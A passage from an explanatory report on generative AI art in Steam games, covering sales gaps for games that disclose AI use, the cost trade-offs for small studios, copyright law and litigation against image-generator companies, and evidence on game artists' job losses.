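The imbalance in the first row is roughly the same as the 2.7 in Burton's estimate and would explain a large part of the gap. If budgets accounted for that much, disclosed games would still have about 38% fewer reviews than others. Explaining the whole gap would require something like the second row, which seems extreme for games that already have similar publishers and experience. But several hidden causes could add up, since a developer with no marketing budget may also be short of time and skill.

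### The census and the modest hit

3DM's *Steam游戏使用AI新调查 每三部就有一部但销量不对等* (2026) attributes fragwyz's census to Sulka Haro, a veteran game producer. In it, fragwyz also compared games that disclosed AI use with all other games released in the same month. The disclosed games were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, or about 3,000 sales. This measure is more useful to independent studios than a median of 4 reviews because it shows how often a game becomes at least a modest success. The sales estimate also has some support in this range.

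Comparing games released in the same month keeps disclosed games from looking worse just because more of them are recent and have had less time to collect reviews. But fragwyz didn't adjust this figure for the developer's experience, publisher or budget. The figure is similar to Burton's 53% gap, but the similarity doesn't confirm either explanation, because developers who use AI could have been short of money, which could have contributed to both results.

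The 55% also includes games that sold well before they had a label. Among better-earning games with a disclosure, 22% added it late. If the same share applies to games with 100 reviews, then games with a label from the start reached that mark at closer to 45% of the rate of others. The correction may be smaller, because some of the 22% came out before Steam had a disclosure form.

The ratio has not improved in two years, even though image generators got much better. This is some evidence against the idea that disclosed games fail because their art is ugly. However, games take a long time to make, and fragwyz points out that most of those made with the newest models are still in development. More beginners may also have started using generators, and their games could have offset any improvement elsewhere.

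Games that disclosed AI use grew from about 3–6% of all sales in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. Their share rose because there were more of them, and they made up an even larger share of new releases, about a third. The headline of GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* quotes the census as finding that "almost none of them make money", but fragwyz adds in the census itself that almost no games do.

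### What ratings add

Madanamootoo and Alla compared ratings, not sales. In a small group of games, the median disclosed game had 85.9% positive reviews, while the median game in the comparison group had 97.8%. They describe the comparison group as favourably selected. A typical game does not get 97.8%, so the 12-point gap mostly reflects their choice of comparison games.

The 85.9% figure is more useful because it is close to the 84.6% that Burton found for disclosed games with at least 100 reviews. The figure for the other games in that analysis was 88.3%. People who buy a reasonably popular disclosed game therefore seem to like it nearly as much as people who buy other games. Madanamootoo and Alla describe this reception as normal for Steam. Both are co-founders of AI companies and would benefit from that conclusion, but Burton's figure supports it.

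People who leave the store page without buying don't write reviews, so a game can have a good rating even if the disclosure reduced its sales. It could lose half its buyers and its rating could stay the same or even rise.

### The $660 million estimate

In December 2025, GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year* reported an estimate by Ichiro Lambe of Totally Human. Lambe counted 10,258 games that disclosed generative AI use, about 8% of the Steam library. Of these, 12 had earned at least $10 million, 33 at least $1 million, and 170 between $100,000 and $1 million.

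The average is about $64,000 per game ($660 million divided by 10,258), but this is a poor guide to what a typical disclosed game earns, since at most 215 of them, or about 2%, earned $100,000 or more. The high earners include *Stellaris*, which came out in 2016 and had a large audience long before Steam had AI disclosures, and a *Call of Duty* game, which sells to the series' existing fans. If one more such game added a disclosure, the total could rise by tens of millions of dollars even if small studios earned no more than before.

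The counts of successful games are more informative than the total. By Valve's figures, 5,863 games earned more than $100,000 in 2025, about 4.6% of a library of roughly 128,000. Games that disclose AI use passed that mark at a little under half the overall rate. The comparison is rough because the figure for disclosed games is an estimate, while Valve's are real. It probably overstates how well disclosed games do relative to the rest, since they are all fairly new or still on sale from active studios, while much of the library is old and hardly sells.

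GamesRadar+ took the $660 million as a sign that using AI seems to have no major financial consequences, but we don't know what the same games would have earned without it. *Call of Duty* could lose a tenth of its buyers over generated art and still be among the best-selling games of the year. Like *Slotbound*, the big earners show that a game can disclose AI use and still succeed, but not whether, or by how much, disclosure reduced their sales.

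### Label, weaker games or worse art

By November 2026, the press had become more careful about causes. In *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり*, Kano (2026) covered a statistical analysis of estimated sales for games that disclosed AI use, and asked in the headline whether disclosure caused the low sales or whether the games would have failed anyway. The published figures rule out some explanations, but not the main ones.

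| Evidence | What it rules out | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Burton's adjusted gap | That publishers, experience, genre and release date, as measured, explain everything | The label, worse games and small budgets |
| fragwyz's 55% | That disclosed games only look worse because they are newer | The label, worse games and weaker developers |
| Ratings | That most buyers of popular disclosed games dislike them | Buyers who stayed away and buyers who never saw the game |
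| The $660 million | That players refuse to buy any disclosed game | Nearly everything else |

A GameDiscoverCo survey gives a rough idea of how much the label alone could reduce sales. In it, 8% of players said they would never buy a game with an AI disclosure and another 23% were not keen. If all of them stayed away, sales would fall by 31%, well short of 53%. Many buyers also never scroll down far enough to see the disclosure.

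Steam could make a small loss bigger, though, because a game that loses a fifth of its early buyers may miss a place on a list that would have brought it many more. People who would never have read the disclosure can also learn about the AI use from press reports or angry posts. A loss of half is therefore possible, but the refusals that players report in surveys would not be enough to cause it.

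Generated art can also put people off without a label. Someone who sees an innkeeper with six fingers on a game's capsule image may never open the store page. The developer would lose that buyer even if Valve abolished disclosures, because the art itself caused the loss. A skilled artist could prevent that by repainting the hand, but the developer would still have to disclose the use of AI, so repainting wouldn't win back buyers who avoid labelled games.

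Weaker developers and smaller budgets probably explain much of the gap, and the label explains some of it. There is no good estimate of the label's share. Disclosing AI use will probably cut a developer's sales somewhat, but there is no good reason to assume it will halve them.

The label's effect may also have changed since these games came out. Fewer than one in five games in Burton's data had a disclosure, while Output Lag reported that 53% of new games had one in November 2026. Buyers may have got used to the label, or begun to use it to skip games in a crowded shop.

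### Which studies could settle it

Games that added an AI disclosure after release already provide the most promising data. The game and its developer are the same the week before and the week after, and only the label is new. An analyst could count each game's weekly reviews before and after the change, then compare them with those of similar games that came out at the same time and never added a label.

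The comparison games are necessary because most games sell less each week even without a label. Suppose a game gets 40 reviews a week before the label and 30 after it, while similar games fall from 40 to 34. Without the label, it would probably have had 34 too, so the label reduced its reviews by 4 out of 34, or about 12%.

The analyst would have to leave out some of these games. Pearl Abyss added its disclosure to *Crimson Desert* after players had found the generated paintings, so any fall in sales could be a reaction to the scandal. The games that added theirs around January 2026 are much better candidates, because many of those developers were probably responding to Valve's new form rather than to angry players. The analyst would also have to exclude weeks with a discount or a large update. The date of the change would sometimes be approximate, since the Wayback Machine, the web archive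 that fragwyz used, doesn't save every page every day.

The result would still apply mainly to successful games some time after launch, when the keenest fans had already bought them. A new game by an unknown developer could lose more sales, because buyers have little besides the store page to judge it by. It could also lose fewer, because few people are paying attention to it.

Another approach is to compare two games by the same developer, one with an AI disclosure and one without. This controls for skill much better than counting years of experience does. But a developer may have used an image generator for the second game because the first one lost money, so an analyst would also need some information about budgets.

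An analyst could test whether generated art affects sales apart from the label by comparing games that disclose generated art with games that disclose only generated translations, since both have the same heading on their store pages. If only the games with generated art sold badly, the heading alone could not be the reason. The developers' budgets would still differ, because a studio that pays for several languages usually has more money.

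Valve could measure the label's effect directly because it knows who visits each store page and who buys. It could show the disclosure near the top of the page to a random half of visitors and leave it further down for the rest. Both groups would see the same game at the same price, and everyone would still have access to the disclosure. If fewer people in the first group bought the game, the more visible label would be the cause.

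## What generated art saves a small studio and what it risks

Developers can often decide whether generated art is worth it by roughly estimating what the art would cost, what a generator would save and how much the game is likely to earn. They don't need to know exactly how much generated art would hurt sales. The legal risks are harder to estimate because courts haven't yet decided most of the important cases.

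### What independent games pay for art

Few developers publish their budgets, and the most detailed ones are old. The developer of *Telepath Tactics*, a strategy game from the mid-2010s, itemized his spending in an article for the trade site Game Developer. Visual art cost $26,497.60, nearly half of the roughly $54,500 he spent in cash. He valued his about 2,320 hours of unpaid programming at another $73,358. Adjusted for inflation, the art would cost around $37,000 today.

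Reality Is Game's *Indie game budget postmortem by Bent Spoon* gives figures for *Girl With a Heart Of*, a smaller game. Its developer spent $14,270 on art: $8,080 for characters, $4,485 for backgrounds and $1,705 for portraits. Publicity, music and dialogue editing cost a total of $2,875. Art takes up so much of these budgets partly because the developers did most of the other work themselves without pay.

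Current prices are easier to find because many illustrators post them online. The table uses the 2026 price list of jetartworksglobal, a seller of character art, and that of cyanidesid, who paints Steam capsules. It also includes prices that buyers reported paying another capsule artist in reviews of the Fiverr listing *I will create steam capsule art*.

| Commission | Price |
|---|---|
| Character, head and shoulders | from $65 |
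| Character, waist up | from $85 |
| Character, full body | from $135 |
| Capsule for an independent studio (cyanidesid) | $500–700 |
| Capsule for a larger studio (cyanidesid) | $1,200–1,500 |
| Capsule, as paid by buyers on Fiverr | $200–400 or $800–1,000 |

Three sellers are too few to represent the whole market, and the character prices are starting prices. Many artists also charge extra for commercial rights, which a game needs. The buyers on Fiverr waited three to six weeks for their commissions, and one of the cheaper capsules needed several rounds of changes because the first version wasn't what the buyer expected.

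### What a generator saves

Most of the cost of using generated art is the labour of choosing pictures, correcting them and making them match. The smallest part is the subscription, which for Midjourney in 2025 was between $10 and $120 a month, depending on the plan.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much time image generators save in game art. The ten studies that Ternar and colleagues reviewed are qualitative and describe developers' experiences without measuring the hours saved. The available figures come from companies and from developers who use the tools, such as OpenAI's six seconds for an image or Désilets's 75 variations in seconds. These figures measure how long an image takes to generate, but a studio needs to know how long it takes to get one it can use.

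The difference probably grows with the size of the game, because each new portrait has to match all the earlier ones. If the developer changes the style halfway through, they have to replace the early portraits. Somebody also has to check each picture for mistakes like the striped shirt in *The Roottrees are Dead*.

For the mystery set in an inn, the comparison might look like this. The prices for portraits and the capsule come from the lists above. The other figures are assumptions, including $200 per background, $30 a month for the generator, and all the hours.

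| | Freelancers | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| 40 portraits | $3,400 | 60 hours |
| 15 backgrounds | $3,000 | 45 hours |
| Store art | $600 | 5 hours |
| Subscription for six months | none | $180 |
| Instructions and feedback for the artists | 28 hours | none |
| Total | $7,000 and 28 hours | $180 and 110 hours |

The generator saves $6,820 in cash but takes 82 more hours of the developer's time. If that time is worth $20 an hour, the saving falls to $5,180. The result doesn't depend much on the guesses about time, because the developer would have to spend more than six and a half hours on each picture before the freelancers became cheaper.

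A developer could also generate the portraits and backgrounds but commission the capsule, the only one of these pictures that nearly every potential buyer sees. Commissioning it would give up less than a tenth of the cash saving. The game would still need an AI disclosure.

### How many lost sales cancel the saving

A studio loses money on generated art if the sales it loses are worth more than the art it didn't have to pay for. The point where the two are equal is:

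Break-even sales = saving ÷ (developer's share × fraction of sales lost)

Suppose a studio has a $40,000 art bill, a little more than the adjusted figure for *Telepath Tactics*, and a generator halves it, saving $20,000. Valve keeps 30% of sales, so the developer gets 70%. If disclosure cut sales by 53%, the full gap that Burton found, the studio would break even at $20,000 ÷ (0.7 × 0.53), or about $54,000 in expected sales without AI. A studio that expected to sell more than that would lose more revenue than it saved on art.

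| Sales lost | Break-even sales without AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | $286,000 |
| 20% | $143,000 |
| 31% | $92,000 |
| 53% | $54,000 |

The last row is close to a worst case, because the label probably explains only part of Burton's gap. The 31% row assumes that everyone who told GameDiscoverCo they were reluctant to buy a game that discloses AI use did not buy one.

These figures are sales after refunds and taxes. A developer who estimates sales by multiplying copies by the full price should use a smaller share, because Impress's example leaves 49% after discounts and lower foreign prices. The break-even point at a 53% loss is then about $77,000. If a publisher takes half of the developer's share and the studio still pays for the art, any of these figures would double.

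A developer whose game would earn almost nothing risks little money by using generated art. By fragwyz's estimate, the median Steam game with any reviews earns about $300, and losing 53% of that would cost its developer $111, so almost any saving on art would be worth more.

But a game like that doesn't justify spending $40,000 on art, so a fair estimate of the saving would replace the $20,000 figure with a comparison to the cheapest art the developer would otherwise have accepted. If that was a $100 asset pack and the generator cost nothing, the break-even point at a 53% loss would be $270, which is less than the median game earns. For many hobby projects, generated art therefore makes little financial difference, and the developer might as well decide on other grounds.

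Expected sales are also higher than typical sales, because a few hits earn most of the money on Steam. If the inn mystery had a 98% chance of earning $1,000 and a 2% chance of earning $1 million, its expected sales would be about $21,000. If generated art cut those sales by 53%, it would cost the studio an expected $7,800, more than the $5,180 it saves. A 10% cut would cost only about $1,500.

Even at 53%, the developer would be better off with generated art 98 times out of 100. Someone who would have to spend their savings on commissions can reasonably care more about those 98 cases than about the average. An established studio that releases a game every two years and depends on an occasional hit should give more weight to the average.

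The formula leaves out any effect of extra art on the game. Without a generator, the developer might have settled for ten portraits instead of forty, and the bigger cast could attract buyers. It also leaves out legal costs, which are unlikely but could far exceed the saving.

### Who owns a generated picture

Most countries give copyright only to works that a person created, so a studio may be free to sell a generated picture but unable to stop others from copying and using it.

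| | Picture made from a prompt alone | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No copyright | Human drawing, repainting or arrangement, which is all that copyright then covers |
| European Union | Probably no copyright | A person's creative choices that show in the picture |
| United Kingdom | Possibly 50 years of protection | Human authorship, which brings longer protection |
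| China | Sometimes protected | Evidence of the user's choices and revisions |

The US Copyright Office refuses to register works generated entirely by AI. The Supreme Court left that position in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The courts in that case didn't have to decide whether a person can become the author by writing a detailed prompt, because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture.

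The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give people enough control over the result to count as its authors. Effort doesn't change this. The office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, unless its maker gave up any claim to the generated parts, even though he said he had entered at least 624 prompts.

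Copyright protects what a person contributes to a generated picture if that contribution shows in the result. If an artist repaints the face of a generated innkeeper, copyright covers the new face but not the coat. If the artist feeds in their own sketch and it is still recognisable in the output, they keep their rights in what came from the sketch. Copyright can also cover a creative arrangement of generated pieces. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered the arrangement of text and pictures in the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* but not the individual Midjourney pictures. In 2025 it registered the image *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had chosen and combined dozens of generated fragments.

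An artist who uses a generated portrait only as a reference and paints a new one owns the painting as usual. A studio that wants to be sure it owns its most important characters therefore has a reason to have a person paint them, even if it generates the background characters.

Each European Union country has its own copyright, but the EU's highest court has set a common standard. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation and show free and creative choices. In 2023, a Prague court applied this standard to a picture made with DALL·E and found no copyright, because no person had created it. The man who sued had also failed to prove that he wrote the prompt. Other EU courts could treat a more elaborate process differently.

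British law has had an unusual rule for computer-generated works since 1988. If a work has no human author, the person who made the necessary arrangements for its creation counts as the author, and copyright lasts 50 years. That person could be the developer who wrote the prompt or the company that built the generator. It is also unclear how a picture without a human author can be original, as the law requires. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to abolish the rule, so it would be risky for a studio to build its business on it.

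Chinese courts have been more willing to protect generated pictures. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man who had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, because his prompts, settings and later adjustments reflected his own judgement. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect pictures of a chair shaped like a butterfly because the designer couldn't show enough of her creative process. A studio that wants protection in China should therefore save its prompts, settings and rejected versions.

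A studio usually has to rely on the law of the country where the copying happens, so the same AI-generated innkeeper could have copyright protection in Beijing but be free for anyone to use in Chicago.

### What a rival may copy

In the United States, a studio probably couldn't use copyright to stop a rival from reusing its purely generated portrait of an innkeeper in another game, or a shop from printing the portrait on mugs. Copyright would still cover the code, the script and anything an artist painted. A rival who also took the innkeeper's name, backstory and lines would be copying the writer's work. Trademark law may also help if buyers would mistake the copy for the original game.

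Anyone who wants to copy a game's art has to work out which parts are generated, and a mistake could be expensive. A rival can use a detailed AI disclosure to identify files that are probably free to copy, though a note that an artist repainted the faces should deter copiers.

This risk is small for most independent games because hardly anyone wants to copy them. Like the sales penalty, it mainly matters to developers with a hit game.

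### The lawsuits against the companies that make generators

A studio that has no copyright in a generated picture can still face a claim from someone who says the picture, or the generator that made it, copied their work. So far the big lawsuits have been against the companies that make and distribute the generators.

The oldest of these is a class action that artists filed in January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later extended to Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the court will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can sue as a group and whether the case can be decided without a trial. The court has delayed the case twice this year and has not set a trial date.

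Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models. That should make it much clearer what the company copied, though the public may never see the data.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, is suing Stability AI in two countries. In the American case, Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs. Stability failed to get most of the claims dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The trial is due to start in January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

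Getty mostly lost its British case in November 2025. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the High Court did not consider Stable Diffusion's model weights, the numbers that training produces, to be infringing copies of Getty's photographs. The court did find limited trademark infringement. It did not decide whether training in Britain would have been legal, because Getty dropped that claim near the end of the trial. The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* records that the judge allowed Getty to appeal over the model weights. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, due in November 2026.

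A newer American suit concerns about 104,000 photographs of cars. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), the defendants argue that training was fair use, that the claims come too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look". The last argument has some force because copyright doesn't normally cover a style.

### Whether training counts as fair use

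The main question in the American cases is whether training is fair use, a defence that sometimes allows copying protected work without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying and the harm it does to the market for the original, among other things. No court has yet finally decided this for an image generator, but several have for other kinds of AI.

Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised the rulings in July. One judge found that Anthropic's training of a language model on books was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. That case settled for $1.5 billion, according to Mills. Another judge thought such training usually wouldn't be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the writers' lawyers hadn't provided the right evidence. He was especially concerned that generated books could flood the market and reduce sales of books written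 by people. Illustrators could make a similar argument about pictures.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on this question for the first time, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that this wasn't fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose.

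Artists can argue that image generators also compete with the people whose work they were trained on. But Ross's tool searched for existing legal texts and didn't produce new works, so the companies that make the generators can argue that their case is different. The Ross decision also doesn't bind the courts in California, where the artists, Disney and Getty are suing.

A ruling in the OpenAI copyright case may come sooner. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides have asked a New York judge to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that he has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The case concerns text, but lawyers in the image cases will surely cite the ruling.

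### What this means for a studio

A picture infringes copyright if it reproduces a substantial part of someone's protected work, so a defeat for Midjourney in court wouldn't automatically make every picture it generated illegal. A generic innkeeper with a red beard probably doesn't infringe, even if the company broke the law when it trained the model. An innkeeper who looks just like a character from a Disney film may infringe whether or not the training was legal.

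The film studios suing Midjourney accuse it of contributing to infringement by its users, a claim that can succeed only if the users infringed copyright themselves. Midjourney wants the court to dismiss that claim, citing a Supreme Court decision in March that limited internet providers' responsibility for what their customers do. The film studios replied that the decision doesn't protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If Midjourney wins this point, copyright owners may have more reason to pursue the users.

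A developer who didn't know that a portrait resembled a protected character can still be liable in the United States, though the damages may be lower. If the copyright owner registered the work in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. A single claim could cost more than the $6,820 saved on the inn mystery, even before legal fees.

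Developers can reduce the risk by leaving the names of artists, films and characters out of their prompts. They can also run an image search on every picture they mean to ship, which won't find every source but should catch famous characters. They can look closely for traces of a signature or watermark, which can cause trademark problems too, as they did for Stability AI in Britain.

European courts may also push the companies to prevent such copies. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces protected news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court doesn't have to follow the adviser, and the case isn't about pictures, but a ruling that followed the opinion would encourage companies to block outputs too close to existing works.

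Getty's British appeal could affect studios that run a model on their own computers. British law can make a business liable for possessing a copy that it knows, or has reason to believe, infringes copyright. If the Court of Appeal decides that model weights can be an infringing copy, a British studio with Stable Diffusion on its hard drive could be at risk, as well as Stability AI. Getty would have little to gain from suing the studio, but the studio might have to stop using the model.

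A more likely problem is that a generator becomes unavailable or more expensive. If the company behind it loses in court, that company may have to pay large damages, retrain its model or withdraw it. The studio could keep selling its finished game but might not be able to make matching portraits for a sequel.

### What stores and publishers make developers promise

In 2023, Valve demanded that developers prove they had rights to a generator's training data. It no longer does, but developers still have to promise that their game contains nothing infringing. They can't fully verify this for generated art, because the companies that make the generators mostly keep their training data secret.

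Publishers usually want more. A typical contract includes several promises, which lawyers call warranties, and generated art affects each of them differently.

| Typical promise | Problem with a generated portrait |
|---|---|
| The developer owns all the art in the game | Untrue in the United States if nobody can own the portrait |
| The art infringes nobody's rights | Probably true, but the developer can't check it fully |
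| The developer will pay the publisher's costs if a promise proves false | The bill may be larger than everything the game earns |

A developer can therefore break the contract even if no artist complains. If a publisher plans to sell mugs with the innkeeper on them and then learns that anyone else can too, it has lost the exclusivity it paid for. Some publishers, such as Hooded Horse, avoid the problem by refusing all generated assets.

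If a publisher accepts generated assets, the developer should list each one in the contract and promise only that it has the right to use them. A small studio should also ask for a limit on what it may have to pay, such as the amount it has received from the publisher. The list will also be useful if a larger company wants to buy the studio, because buyers normally check who owns the art.

Generator companies' terms of service commonly give users whatever rights exist in the output, but this doesn't solve the ownership problem because the companies can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. The terms can also include conditions that a studio stops meeting as it grows. Midjourney, for example, has required companies with more than $1 million in yearly revenue to buy one of its more expensive plans to own what they make.

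Some companies that sell image generators offer to cover their customers' legal costs. Adobe does this for certain business customers of Firefly, which it says it trained on licensed and public domain material. Such offers often exclude cheaper plans and pictures that a customer has altered. OpenAI's business terms, for example, have excluded altered output. An artist who repaints a generated character's face gives the studio something it can own, but the studio may then lose the company's protection if somebody sues.

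## What has happened to game artists' work

The developer of the inn mystery saves $6,820 by using a generator, and artists lose $7,000 in commissions if the developer would otherwise have hired them. Most public statistics on AI and game jobs count layoffs, which leave out freelancers who were never hired. Layoffs are only one of four ways generated art can affect artists' work.

| Effect | Example | In layoff counts? |
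|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | A studio dismisses four of its six illustrators | Yes, but usually without the cause |
| Commissions never offered | A developer generates forty portraits they would have paid for | No |
| Tasks changed | An illustrator repaints generated hands instead of drawing the character | No |
| Beginners not hired | A studio stops advertising its junior post | No |

### Layoffs since 2022

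Madanamootoo and Alla cite estimates of the jobs lost across the whole games industry, in all professions:

| Year | Estimated layoffs |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,500 |
| 2023 | 10,500 |
| 2024 | 15,650 |
| 2025 | 9,200 |
| 2026, to about July | 4,600 |

About 44,000 jobs were lost in the first four years, 61% of them in North America. Image generators can't have caused much of the 2022 loss, because the popular ones only reached the public in the middle of that year.

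The usual explanation is the pandemic, when people stuck at home bought more games, and companies hired staff and acquired studios as if the boom would last. A programmer in India told GDC that their company had gone on a buying spree before another company bought it, and that investors now wanted quick returns to put into generative AI. If that is common, artists can lose their jobs because of AI even if it produces no art, because it competes with game studios for investment. Worldwide sales of game content still reached a record $195.6 billion in 2025.

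In GDC's survey, from around the end of 2025, 17% of respondents had been laid off in the previous 12 months, and another 11% in the 12 months before that. The share for the past year was 15% at independent studios and 19% at AAA studios. GDC concludes that layoffs have got worse, but yearly estimates of layoffs fell by 41% from 2024 to 2025. Those estimates miss many small cuts because they rely heavily on public announcements, and GDC had changed whom it surveyed. It is therefore hard to say whether layoffs rose or fell as the generators improved.

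Game designers, a group that includes writers, had the highest layoff rate in the survey, at 20%. If image generators had caused most of the layoffs, artists would probably have had the highest rate.

### The reasons employers give

GDC asked people affected by layoffs to name up to three reasons their employers had given. Restructuring was the most common at 43%, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38% each, cancelled projects at 32% and a change of strategy at 31%. Only 6% said their employer had cited automation or AI. At independent studios, the most common reason was market conditions.

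Employers have good reason not to mention AI, because players may punish them for using it. Guo and Wen (2025), in *"Covertly Using" Generative AI in China's Gaming Industry*, quote a publishing manager who says that everyone uses AI in secret and that companies would never give it as the reason for a layoff, even if it was. "Restructuring" also describes a layoff more than it explains it, so a studio that dismisses four illustrators because the other two now use Midjourney can truthfully use the word.

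Other employers may exaggerate AI's part. A company with shareholders may find it easier to say that new tools have made some staff unnecessary than to admit that its last game sold poorly. Employees can also misjudge the cause, because they see colleagues lose their jobs after new tools are introduced but rarely see the company's accounts. When GDC asked why layoffs were rising, many of the roughly 1,200 people who answered blamed AI, but they also blamed mismanagement, greed and tariffs.

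Madanamootoo and Alla think nobody can currently establish whether AI causes layoffs, and they are probably right about the industry as a whole. AI's true share of layoffs is likely higher than 6%, but it would rival the end of the pandemic boom as a cause only if a great many layoffs attributed to restructuring were actually due to AI.

### The layoffs at King

King, the Microsoft-owned maker of *Candy Crush Saga*, is one of the most cited cases. In July 2025, mobilegamer.biz's *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools* reported on a plan to cut about 200 jobs, based on interviews with anonymous employees. One of them said most of the level designers were losing their jobs after spending months building tools to make levels faster, and that "those AI tools are basically replacing the teams". The employee said King was also removing copywriters whose own AI tools could now do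 their work.

King and Microsoft had not commented when the article came out. An employee who attended the meetings said managers gave staff other reasons, namely that they wanted fewer layers of management and that people had become too specialised. In May, Fortune (2025) had reported that AI helped King's developers create levels for a game that already had more than 18,700 of them. Such a tool can help designers and also allow the company to employ fewer of them.

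The employees' account is believable, but it provides little evidence about art, because they described the replacement of level designers and writers, and the article doesn't mention artists. A puzzle level is also easier to automate than a portrait, because software can play it thousands of times to check that it is solvable and about as hard as intended. Studios have no such test for whether an innkeeper's portrait suits the game's story.

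### Chinese illustrators in 2023 and since

The best-known reports about artists come from China. In April 2023 the technology news site Rest of World interviewed seven game illustrators there. One freelancer, Amber Yu, used to earn 3,000 to 7,000 yuan ($430 to $1,000) for a promotional poster. She said these commissions had disappeared since February, and game companies now offered her a tenth of her old rate to fix the lighting or skewed body parts in AI-generated pictures.

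An art studio in Chongqing that supplied large game developers had dismissed five of its 15 character illustrators that year. Xu Yingying, who worked there, thought image generators were part of the reason. Leo Li, a recruiter in Hangzhou, estimated that the number of illustrator jobs had fallen by about 70% in a year.

Li's figure is one recruiter's estimate, and he attributed it to regulation and a slowing economy as well as AI. Many illustrators would have lost work in 2021 and 2022 even without AI image generators. In 2021 the Chinese government stopped licensing new games for months, which put thousands of developers out of business. According to Guo and Wen, China's games industry revenue then fell by 10% in 2022, its sharpest drop in eight years.

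NetEase told Rest of World that it trained its models on its own or licensed material and wanted to help its artists work faster. Tencent and miHoYo did not respond to the publication. The head of Huanxiong Studio, a smaller company in Chengdu that had begun using Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, said the tools couldn't replace any of the studio's staff because they couldn't come up with designs for a client's specific needs.

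Guo and Wen's study covers the two years after that article, though they interviewed only nine people. One was an artist at a small firm that drew art for other companies. As its clients turned to AI, the firm dismissed more than half of its employees and faced bankruptcy. Two other interviewees confirmed that studios of all sizes were using AI to generate simple assets they used to outsource. Four of the nine had lost a job in the previous four years, but they attributed this to restructured projects.

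The outsourcing firm's clients caused those job losses by no longer sending it work, without having to dismiss anyone themselves. The dismissals happened at a company most players have never heard of, so news about layoffs at famous studios will leave out much of the effect on artists.

Character art seems to have been safer. Guo and Wen found that Chinese companies rarely shipped generated characters, because players pay for characters directly and examine them closely. The companies were much more willing to use generated backgrounds. Makers of simple browser games worried less about their players' opinions and used generated art more freely.

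### What studies of freelance markets found

Economists have better data on freelancers who find work online. Brookings explains that these markets are a good place to look for early effects because contracts are short and the platforms record every job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest such platforms, between January 2022 and April 2023. They compared designers, image editors and artists with freelancers whose work had little to do with pictures, before and after OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 in April 2022. They attributed only the difference between the two groups to image generators.

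CoBS Insights' *AI tools cause a decline in freelancer work and income* (2023) reports the first results of a study of freelancers, in which those who worked with images had 3.7% fewer jobs a month and 9.4% lower earnings. The economists later revised these figures to 2.1% and 5.2%, so people who still quote the first version overstate the loss. Freelancers in the study earned an average of about $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2% drop is about $10 a month.

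The revised figures may be too low. The economists collected the profiles in April 2023, so they missed illustrators who had already closed their accounts. They also had only a few months of data from before DALL·E 2, which makes it harder to tell whether illustrators' work was already declining.

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) reports a much larger effect on another large platform. After image generators appeared, the number of job posts for image creation fell by 17% compared with posts for jobs that require manual skills. The data cover almost two million posts in 61 countries between July 2021 and July 2023, according to Workplace Insight's *GenAI is already driving down demand for freelancers*. The Decoder notes that the image category includes graphic design, and that the crisis in the games industry may also have reduced demand.

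The 17% and the 2.1% don't necessarily conflict. Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs that clients offered, while Hui, Reshef and Zhou counted the jobs that each remaining freelancer got. If a sixth of the offers disappear and many illustrators give up, those who stay may each get almost as many jobs as before. The 17% is therefore the better guide to how much less work clients offered, although it doesn't measure what the remaining work paid.

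*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* covers American artists from 2017 to 2024 and seems to contradict both studies. It finds little sign of lower earnings through 2023 and mixed evidence on employment. But it compares artists by how much of their work a language model such as ChatGPT could do, so a writer may count as more exposed than an illustrator. One of its two data sets also comes from employers and leaves out freelancers. The paper is some evidence against a general collapse in artists' incomes, but weak evidence about how image generators affected illustrators.

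#### How closely this resembles game art

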